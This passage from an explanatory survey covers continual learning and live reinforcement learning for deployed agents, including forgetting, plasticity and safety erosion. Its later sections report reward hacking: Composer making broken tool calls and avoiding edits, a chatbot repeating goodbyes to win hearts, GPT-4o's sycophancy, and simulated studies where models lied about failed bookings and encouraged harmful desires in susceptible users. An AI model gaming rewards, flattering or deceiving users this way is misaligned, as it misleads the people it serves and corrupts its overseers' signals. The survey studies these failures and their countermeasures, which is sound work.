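*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies. A developer can cap or ignore extreme ratios, use a more precise number format in both programs, or make both programs calculate in the same order. If a model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, the training program can reuse the sub-network choices made during serving. Exact matching eliminates the mismatch, and in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), it raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 0.60 to 0.73. But it tends to make serving slower, which matters more when people are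 waiting for answers.

### Exploring on real users

An agent has to try different actions to learn from a policy gradient, and in live use somebody receives the result of each experiment.

Suppose a support agent's usual reply solves 80% of cases, and it tries a different reply on 5% of requests. If the new reply solves only 60%, the experiment causes one extra failure per 100 requests. That may be acceptable, but finding small improvements takes a long time. To distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 80% reliably, a developer needs roughly 900 cases for each reply. At a 5% trial rate, collecting 900 cases of the new reply takes about 18,000 requests.

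Replay gets more training from each attempt, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Importance ratios only reweight recorded actions, so they can't help with actions the old policy never tried. Some serving software makes this worse by choosing only among the most probable tokens, which gives all others zero probability. Yang and colleagues turned off this filtering in their experiments because their analysis requires every token to remain possible.

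Average reward is a poor guide when an action can't be undone. A coding agent that deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 tasks could still have a high average reward. A large penalty would make another deletion less likely, but only after one customer had lost their data. The developer has to prevent such actions by withholding permission, requiring approval or letting the agent practise on a copy, for example. The developer can then limit exploration to choices that are easy to reverse, such as the wording of a draft or the order in which the agent reads files.

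Whether an action is reversible depends on the situation. An edit to a file can be undone if the project has a saved history, but may be permanent if it doesn't. Someone can correct a misleading answer, but only before the user acts on it.

There is little direct evidence on how to explore safely with real users. The attackers in CLaaS and the changing preferences in Hou and colleagues' writing task were simulated. Hou and colleagues say that adapting to real users would require stronger safeguards, monitoring and a privacy review. Cursor Tab learns from real people, but its experiments are unusually safe because a bad one is normally just a suggestion that the programmer rejects.

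## Keeping old abilities and the capacity to learn

A long series of updates can make an agent worse even if each one teaches it something useful. Training on new data may erase earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Long training can also leave a network slower to learn, which they call loss of plasticity.

### How new training damages old abilities

A network's abilities share the same weights, so an update for one task also changes its behaviour on others. For example, a model might have two weights and output w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the inputs and both weights start at 1. On the old task, a = 1 and b = 1, and the model correctly outputs 2. A new task has a = 1 and b = 0 and needs an output of 3. Training raises w₁ to 3, which solves the new task but raises the output on the old task to 4.

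The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new task can't find them because b = 0 makes the gradient for w₂ zero. The model has enough capacity for both tasks, but the new data contains no information about the old one. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a sufficiently large network should have room for new material and still make the same predictions as before on earlier examples.

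The old data may be unavailable after release. Users withdraw consent, companies delete logs, and developers who build on someone else's open model usually never had its training data.

Even training on correct examples can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express the same correct answer in several forms. If the examples for a new task use one form more than others, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains the classifier to prefer that form, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct form equally avoids this in the idealised case.

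### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, a developer tests the model on every task after every round of training. For example, a developer who trains a model on task A, then B, then C would test it on all three tasks after each round.

| Score (%) | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After round 1 (A) | 70 | 36 | 18 |
| After round 2 (B) | 62 | 66 | 30 |
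| After round 3 (C) | 54 | 60 | 58 |

Let R_(i,j) be the score on task j after round i, and K the number of tasks. Backward transfer compares each task's final score with its score just after training on it:

BWT = Σ (R_(K,k) − R_(k,k)) / (K − 1), summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

Here it is [(54 − 70) + (60 − 66)] / 2 = −11, so the model lost an average of 11 points on the first two tasks. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helped with tasks the model had not yet trained on:

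FWT = Σ (R_(k−1,k) − R_(0,k)) / (K − 1), summed over k = 2 to K.

That gives [(36 − 30) + (30 − 20)] / 2 = 8. (Fallah and colleagues' forgetting figures for CLaaS use a related measure, the fall from the best earlier score.)

Neither number measures abilities outside the table. An agent could score well on both and still have become worse at following instructions, so developers also need general test results from before the first round.

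### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning at equal performance on a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. For the language model, the reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for moving away from the original policy. Because a gentler training run forgets less but also learns less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached.

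Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the policy had moved on the new task, measured as the average of

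KL(π₀ ‖ π)

over new-task requests, where π₀ is the original policy and π the trained one. A developer can calculate this without any old data.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the link in detail by training a small network to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, then training it further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. Measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

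A small example shows why the two methods move the policy by different amounts. Suppose that outputs A and B are both correct, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning removes the wrong outputs and keeps the proportions of the correct ones, giving 0.8 and 0.2. SFT on examples that always use B moves towards 0 and 1. Both policies are always right, but the first has a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69 and the second of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. (These figures use the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment.)

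This explanation implies that SFT should cause little forgetting if its examples require only a small shift. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the digit labels that required the smallest shift, SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also found that learning from failures did not explain why reinforcement learning protected old abilities. A version that trained only on the current model's successes preserved them about as well as GRPO, while a method that trained on both good and bad answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

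### Later tests of the claim

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) independently reached the same main conclusion. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. "Loss" is the average drop in scores on other tasks, including refusing harmful requests, so a negative loss is an improvement. The SFT examples came from a larger Llama model.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
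|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They also attribute the difference to on-policy data, since removing GRPO's KL penalty or its group comparison had little effect on forgetting in most tests. But in their experiments, the KL divergence from the original policy did not always predict how much a model forgot, so it is better treated as a warning sign than as a reliable measure of forgetting.

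A live agent often trains on attempts from a slightly older checkpoint, a case that Shenfeld and colleagues did not study. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that training data doesn't have to come from the latest checkpoint to limit forgetting. In their experiments, SFT caused severe forgetting when all the correct answers came from the original model, but little or none when new answers were generated at the start of each pass through the data.

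Luo, Wang and colleagues present the strongest challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026). They argue that earlier studies used old benchmarks that models may have seen in pretraining, or tasks that were too similar. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

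With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% when measured just after each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. These averages include the last task, which had no later training to cause forgetting, so the average loss on the other four was larger, about 14 percentage points for GRPO and 28 for SFT. Reinforcement learning caused about half as much forgetting, but a loss of 14 points in five rounds would be serious for an agent that updates every day.

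Luo and colleagues also explain why KL divergence on the new task can be misleading. They prove that the change in a policy's behaviour on an old task's requests limits how much it can lose on that task. A policy can change very little on today's requests and a lot on last month's, unless the two are similar.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. This result depended on the combination of on-policy learning, a large pretrained model, and training limited to a LoRA adapter.

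### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a developer may have worked examples and no reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a 2026 follow-up to *RL's Razor*, tested whether its method, SDFT, could learn from examples instead and still forget little. SDFT trains a student model to imitate a teacher, and only the teacher sees the example. On tool-use tasks, seeing the example raised the teacher's success rate from 42% to 100%, yet the teacher stayed much closer to the original policy than an SFT-trained model did (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

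The table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on six general benchmarks. "Repair" means extra training after SFT, in which the fine-tuned model learns from the original model on general requests.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
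| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more and forgot less in all three cases. When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones, while under SFT each skill declined once training on the next began. The averages don't show every loss, however. After chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with SDFT and to 35.3 with SFT.

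SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long, because the model has to write answers during training. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. At 3 billion parameters, SDFT did worse than SFT on the chemistry questions, but at 14 billion it led by seven points. The student sometimes copies the teacher's habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when it has no text.

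A model trained on its own outputs can still lose old abilities. In experiments by Adhinarta and colleagues, SDPO, a method similar to SDFT, lowered accuracy outside the subject the model was trained on. SDPO's teacher, unlike SDFT's, has no expert demonstration, so the quality of the teacher's information may explain part of the difference in retention between the two methods.

### Eight methods on sequences of tasks

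*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* turned standard benchmarks into sequences to compare prompt rewriting, SFT, distillation, reinforcement learning and methods that compress context. In the first sequence, Qwen3-8B trained on 500 examples each of tool use, finance and biology. Only the SDFT method finished at or above its starting score on all three. Scores for the two compression methods mostly stayed flat or declined.

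The way prompt rewriting selects its prompts helps explain why its gains in finance soon disappeared. As *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) points out, such methods typically accept a new prompt if it does better on the current task, without checking earlier ones. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested three methods that improve the software around a model, and found that gains built up over two rounds only when the method also checked for regressions. (They work for the company that makes the method with that check.)

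In the test on facts that had changed in Wikipedia, the distillation methods at first seemed to do badly. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

Much of that result came from the data. Many of the changes were only new formatting or reordered lists, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. After the researchers removed doubtful edits and allowed partial credit, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, but neither SDFT nor SFT learned the new ones. GRPO and the method labelled SDPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last month, where SDPO had started at 0.17. The cleaned test is the better guide to how the methods update facts, but the original is still a useful warning because a deployed agent's logs will contain plenty of meaningless changes.

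At predicting share prices from annual reports, SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while GRPO and prompt rewriting both got worse. But the last test covers only 50 reports from a single year, and random guessing would score at least 62% on that many reports about 6% of the time.

Two methods in this comparison also differ from the published methods of the same name. SDFT's teacher was the frozen checkpoint from the previous stage, whereas the original teacher is slowly updated to follow the student. The original experiments found that the student learns less from a frozen teacher, which may be why this version failed to pick up new facts. "SDPO" here was a form of preference training on better and worse answers, which is quite different from the method of Hübotter and colleagues. Each stage also had only about 16 updates, far fewer than a live agent would accumulate.

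### Losing the capacity to learn

A network that has lost plasticity may still do its old tasks well, but it learns new ones more slowly or less completely than a fresh network would. Possible causes include units that stop responding to any input, and so receive no gradient, and weights so large that each update changes them relatively little.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that standard deep networks trained on a long series of image-recognition tasks gradually came to learn no better than shallow ones. Randomly resetting a small fraction of little-used units throughout training kept the deep networks able to learn.

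Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on a sequence of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. All the models, which had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, eventually became worse at learning. Larger models lasted longer, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The loss also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

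These models are much smaller than those that run current agents, and the experiment trained them for a long time on general text rather than briefly updating an adapter. It shows that transformers can lose plasticity, but not when a deployed agent would. An operator can check for this loss by giving each new checkpoint the same short training exercise and comparing how much each one learns. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem until the agent failed to adapt to something important.

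### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What the developer must keep | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples, or a model that can recreate them | Extra training in every update |
| Penalty on drift | An earlier checkpoint | Slower learning of new tasks |
| Separate adapters | One adapter per user or task | Less data for each adapter |
| Specialists distilled back | The specialists' successful attempts | Two stages of training |
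| Restart from the base model | All the data still worth learning from | Repeating old training |

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new data. In the two-weight model, training on both examples leads to the weights that solve both tasks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified model that the share of old examples matters for SFT: if they make up 20% of the data, the ideal result keeps 20% of its probability on the old behaviour.

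If the old training data is no longer available, the model can generate substitute examples before it trains on anything new. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, this method fully preserved the earlier skills of a 2-million-parameter model that learned four simple number tasks in turn. A deployed agent would need examples covering far more abilities, and those it generates may repeat its mistakes or reveal private text it has memorised.

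Penalties on drift avoid storing examples. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds

(λ/2) Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

to the loss, where θ̃_k is the old value of weight k, F_k estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, giving the penalty the same strength as the new task's squared error leaves w₁ at 2. The new task then gets 2 instead of 3 and the old one gets 3 instead of 2. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't find the solution that replay finds.

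Estimating F_k for billions of weights takes a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues instead assume that the weights that changed most during earlier tasks matter most for those tasks, and penalise further changes to them. After five tasks, their method averaged 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. The protected set grows with every task, though, and five tasks are too few to show whether it would eventually obstruct learning. A standard KL penalty on new-task data is simpler, but across model sizes it reduced learning without reliably improving retention.

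Giving each user a separate adapter prevents one user's training from overwriting another's. Storage is manageable, since an adapter with 0.5% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 80 megabytes at two bytes per weight, or 8 terabytes for 100,000 users. The larger drawback is that users no longer benefit from one another's data, which probably helps explain why the separate models in the OpenClaw-RL experiments learned more slowly than the shared one. New training can also overwrite what an adapter learned earlier from its own user.

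Robotics researchers have combined separate learning with a shared model. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) presents PLD (probe, learn, distil), which works in three stages:

1. The developer freezes the general robot model and trains small specialists by reinforcement learning. Each specialist adds a correction to the general model's movements.
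2. The general model and the specialists attempt the tasks together, and the system records the successes.
3. SFT trains the general model on those records.

PLD reached about 99% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks, and also worked on real robots. Trial and error changes only the specialists, so developers can discard a failed one without harming the main model. The last stage is still SFT, but it trains on attempts that the general model helped produce. This should limit forgetting if the explanation in *RL's Razor* is right, although high success on the trained tasks doesn't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

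Restarting from the base model removes accumulated drift and restores the plasticity the network had at release, but the developer must then use stored data to reteach everything the model has learned since. If a week's data takes one unit of training, a year of weekly updates requires 52 units, while restarting every week and training on all the data so far requires 1,378. Restarting once a quarter and updating normally in between requires 178. At each restart, the model also loses anything it learned from data the company has since deleted. This can remove useful learning, but it helps when a user has asked the company to remove what the model learned.

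## When the policy learns to please the feedback and not to do the task

An agent can keep all its old abilities, continue to learn quickly and still become less useful, because training improves whatever the reward measures. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers intended. It also happens before release. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. Cursor reports that in one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

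Live use gives an agent more ways to earn reward without doing the task. Software logs what people do, discards some of the records and converts the rest into numbers, and a mistake at any of these stages can lead to bad behaviour being rewarded. An agent can also get better feedback by flattering or misleading the people who give it, whereas politeness doesn't affect the result of a test suite.

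### Two shortcuts in Cursor's Composer

Composer's live loop turns billions of tokens of real use into a new checkpoint about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues, who described the loop in March 2026, say this speed also matters because older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In their A/B tests of Composer 1.5, kept edits rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%.

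They also describe two shortcuts that Composer learned. The first involved the tools it calls to read files or run commands. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. The table shows the incentive with made-up numbers for a task with a 20% chance of success, where success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1.

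| | Average reward before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Broken tool call | None, because the program discards the example | −1 |

A discarded broken call has no direct effect on the weights. But on tasks the model usually fails, the policy gradient makes genuine attempts less probable. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the alternatives become more probable, including the broken call. The problem doesn't arise on a task with an 80% chance of success, because a genuine attempt earns an average reward of +0.6. Cursor fixed the reward by counting broken calls as negative examples.

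The other shortcut was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward came from the edits, so code that Composer never wrote could not lower its reward. For example, if an edit earns 1 when the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, an edit with a 30% chance of being kept earns −0.4 on average.

| | Average reward before the repair | With a cost for needless questions |
|---|---|---|
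| Risky edit | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | −0.5 |

This is harder to fix because asking is sometimes right. Cursor Tab's reward gives silence a zero so that the model will hold back when it is unsure. Composer's incentive to hold back never reversed, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but has not published the new formula. The penalty in the table is only one possibility, and applying it to every question would encourage careless guesses at ambiguous requests.

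This shortcut could also improve one of the A/B measures, because an agent that attempts only safe edits will have a larger share of them kept. Nothing suggests this explains the 2.28%, but the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits made.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

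That last step is true but doesn't help much, because reward hacking happens where the reward and users' wishes differ. Composer's history gives the argument mixed support. The program discarded the examples with broken calls, so complaints about them could not affect the reward, and only monitoring revealed the excess questions. On the other hand, some simulated hacks would be harmless in real work. A programmer who had lost a function would probably be glad if the agent recovered its signature from a cache.

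The argument works best when users can see the failure and their reactions reach the developer. A programmer soon notices code that won't run, but may keep code with a hidden security flaw for months.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used the heart reactions people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's replies as feedback. These reactions measure something other than whether the chatbot finished the task. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the chatbot, identical except for the weight on hearts, then each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

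| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one in the training data. The models trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that put the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Hearts kept increasing, so they did not correct this behavior. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so even the 28% rise means fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 replies, and hearts give almost no information about users who were merely annoyed.

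Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude fit the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

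Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice or judgement and showed signs of regret. Users therefore marked down the failures they recognised but rated some others above average. The comparison is between different conversations, so it can't show how the same person would have rated a better reply.

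### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Together with other changes, it says, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

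The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy, and began rolling back fully to an earlier version on Monday.

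*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In the A/B tests, people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. After release, vocal users complained publicly, including one whose idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" ChatGPT had encouraged. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged, but the company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

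This partly supports Cursor's argument, since users exposed the problem within days. But they did so through public complaints, while the ratings and return visits had favoured the faulty model. The complaints forced OpenAI to withdraw only the more extreme version. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training on preferences has this effect. Their analysis starts from the ideal policy behind DPO, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Suppose a user states a false belief, the model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. With β = 1, the ideal policy agrees

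0.3e^0.5 / (0.3e^0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 41%

of the time. A second round with the same scores would raise this to 54%. If corrections scored 0.5 more instead, the first round would reduce agreement to 21%. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever preference the reward contains, and has little effect if the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of many prompts containing a mistaken belief, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger sample made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, as they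 do in nearly all live ratings, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves.

### Manipulation aimed at a susceptible few

A sycophantic model is relatively easy to notice because it treats everyone badly in much the same way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed that training can produce behavior that is harder to find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had language models play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained a small Llama model on those ratings, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

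In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users discussed harmful desires, such as taking drugs, as they might with a therapist. Only some of them gave good ratings when the model encouraged these desires. Even when these susceptible users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving the others suitable advice.

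Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give 1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, while everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. A policy that gives each group the response it rates highly earns 1, only 0.04 more than sound advice for everyone. 98% of users still get good advice, so neither figure would alarm a developer.

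The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. Removing conversations that a judge model considered harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to discourage bookings instead, which the judge was less likely to catch. Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity after training.

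These results show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how often it does so in real products. The users were simulated, Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. Simulated users may also exaggerate the problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that models used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, more often in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones.

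El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, repeated part of the finding in other settings. They trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. In nine of ten comparisons, the models produced more misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content after training, although one model's social-media posts became more accurate. Some of the relative increases were large, but the starting rates were often low. The largest relative increase was for disinformation in posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

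Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That model's rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of its appeal probably came from better writing. The result shows that success with simulated customers can carry over to real ones, but it doesn't show that deception won people over.

### When the policy changes the people who train it

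Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the source of reward as fixed. In live use, the policy also affects its users. If π_t is the policy after t updates, and u_t stands for its users with their current beliefs and habits, then

π_(t+1) = F(π_t, u_t) and u_(t+1) = G(u_t, π_t).

F is the training step, which depends on how users react to the current policy. G is the policy's effect on users. The policy can change what users believe or expect and which users stay.

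The second effect can occur even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 50 users prefer flattery and 50 prefer frankness, and an update makes the agent slightly more flattering. If ten of the users who prefer frankness leave, 56% of those remaining prefer flattery, and their ratings push the next update further toward it. This resembles the collapse of models that reward their own agreement, except that here the agreement comes from people.

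An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) supports one link in this loop, where the policy changes people's judgement in a way that also improves its ratings. In the experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

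The Meta experiment supports the other link, from users' reactions to the policy. Neither study followed the same people through several updates, so the strength of the whole loop is unknown. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI later released a less validating model, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. These complaints would fit a feedback loop, though the users may have preferred a warm chatbot all along.

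### Warning signs and countermeasures

As with collapse under self-reward, the reward keeps rising, so a sudden change in the agent's behavior is more informative than the reward. Composer's falling edit rate and the farewells in Meta's chatbot were both easy to count once somebody looked. A developer should also count the examples that the training program discards and compare them with those it keeps. If most of the discarded examples come from difficult tasks, the filter may be hiding failures.

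Held-out measures help only if they cover the behaviour that training might distort and are not used in the reward. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes separate tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that need an answer but no edits. These tests could show whether the model edits too much or too little. General benchmarks are less useful, as Williams and colleagues found, so a developer should also test the model on conversations like those it trained on. OpenAI now says it will block a release over poor behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

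Delayed outcomes can reveal failures that users miss at first, such as a booking that doesn't exist or code that someone has to rewrite a month later. Jackson and colleagues expect agents that work for hours to get less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. But the outcome has to concern the task. Return rates are a poor check on flattery, since the withdrawn GPT-4o update did well on that measure and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to return to the sycophantic chatbot.

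Averages can hide harm to a small group. If an agent misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. Auditors therefore need to sample separately by type of user and request. Meta's biggest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship, which would be sensible places to start. Finding vulnerable users may require the company to infer sensitive facts about them, which would intrude on their privacy.

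Developers can also limit how strongly feedback changes the policy. When Meta gave hearts a lower weight, the model avoided the repetitive goodbyes, although "bye" still became nearly three times as common. All three versions had a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, so the penalty alone did not prevent the hack. When updates are frequent, developers should measure drift from a fixed earlier checkpoint as well as from the last one, because many small changes can add up.

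A more targeted approach is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ when the model agrees with a false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the example above, where agreement scores 0.5 too much, λ would be 0.5. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also helpful. This should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

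## How safety training and goals can shift under repeated updates

A reward can measure everyday work correctly and still leave out behavior that such work rarely tests. Before release, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and stay within its instructions. Later updates change the same weights that these behaviors depend on, so an update for coding or customer service can unintentionally weaken them, even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

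### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

When updates weaken an agent's safety training, the mechanism is ordinary forgetting, but the loss is harder to notice than a loss of other skills. Users complain if the agent gets worse at its job, but few complain if it stops refusing dangerous requests, because most never make such requests and those who do want an answer.

Task rewards can also work directly against refusals. Refusing a harmless task earns nothing, so training makes refusals less likely. Suppose a model refuses with probability σ(s + v), where s depends on the request and v is a general inclination to refuse. Let s be 3 for dangerous requests and −3 for harmless ones, with v starting at 0. The model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and, by mistake, 5% of harmless ones. If training on harmless tasks lowers v to −2, mistaken refusals fall to 0.7%, but the model now refuses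 only 73% of dangerous requests. A real model could learn to distinguish the two kinds of request better, but harmless examples alone don't train it to do so.

Safety training may also be shallow. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a small change to those tokens could turn a refusal into compliance.

Researchers knew that fine-tuning could weaken safety training before agents began updating themselves. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) adds that as few as ten examples designed for the purpose can break a model's safety training. In that earlier work, people chose the data and usually trained once, whereas a self-updating agent trains many times on data that nobody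 may have read.

### Safety before and after self-training

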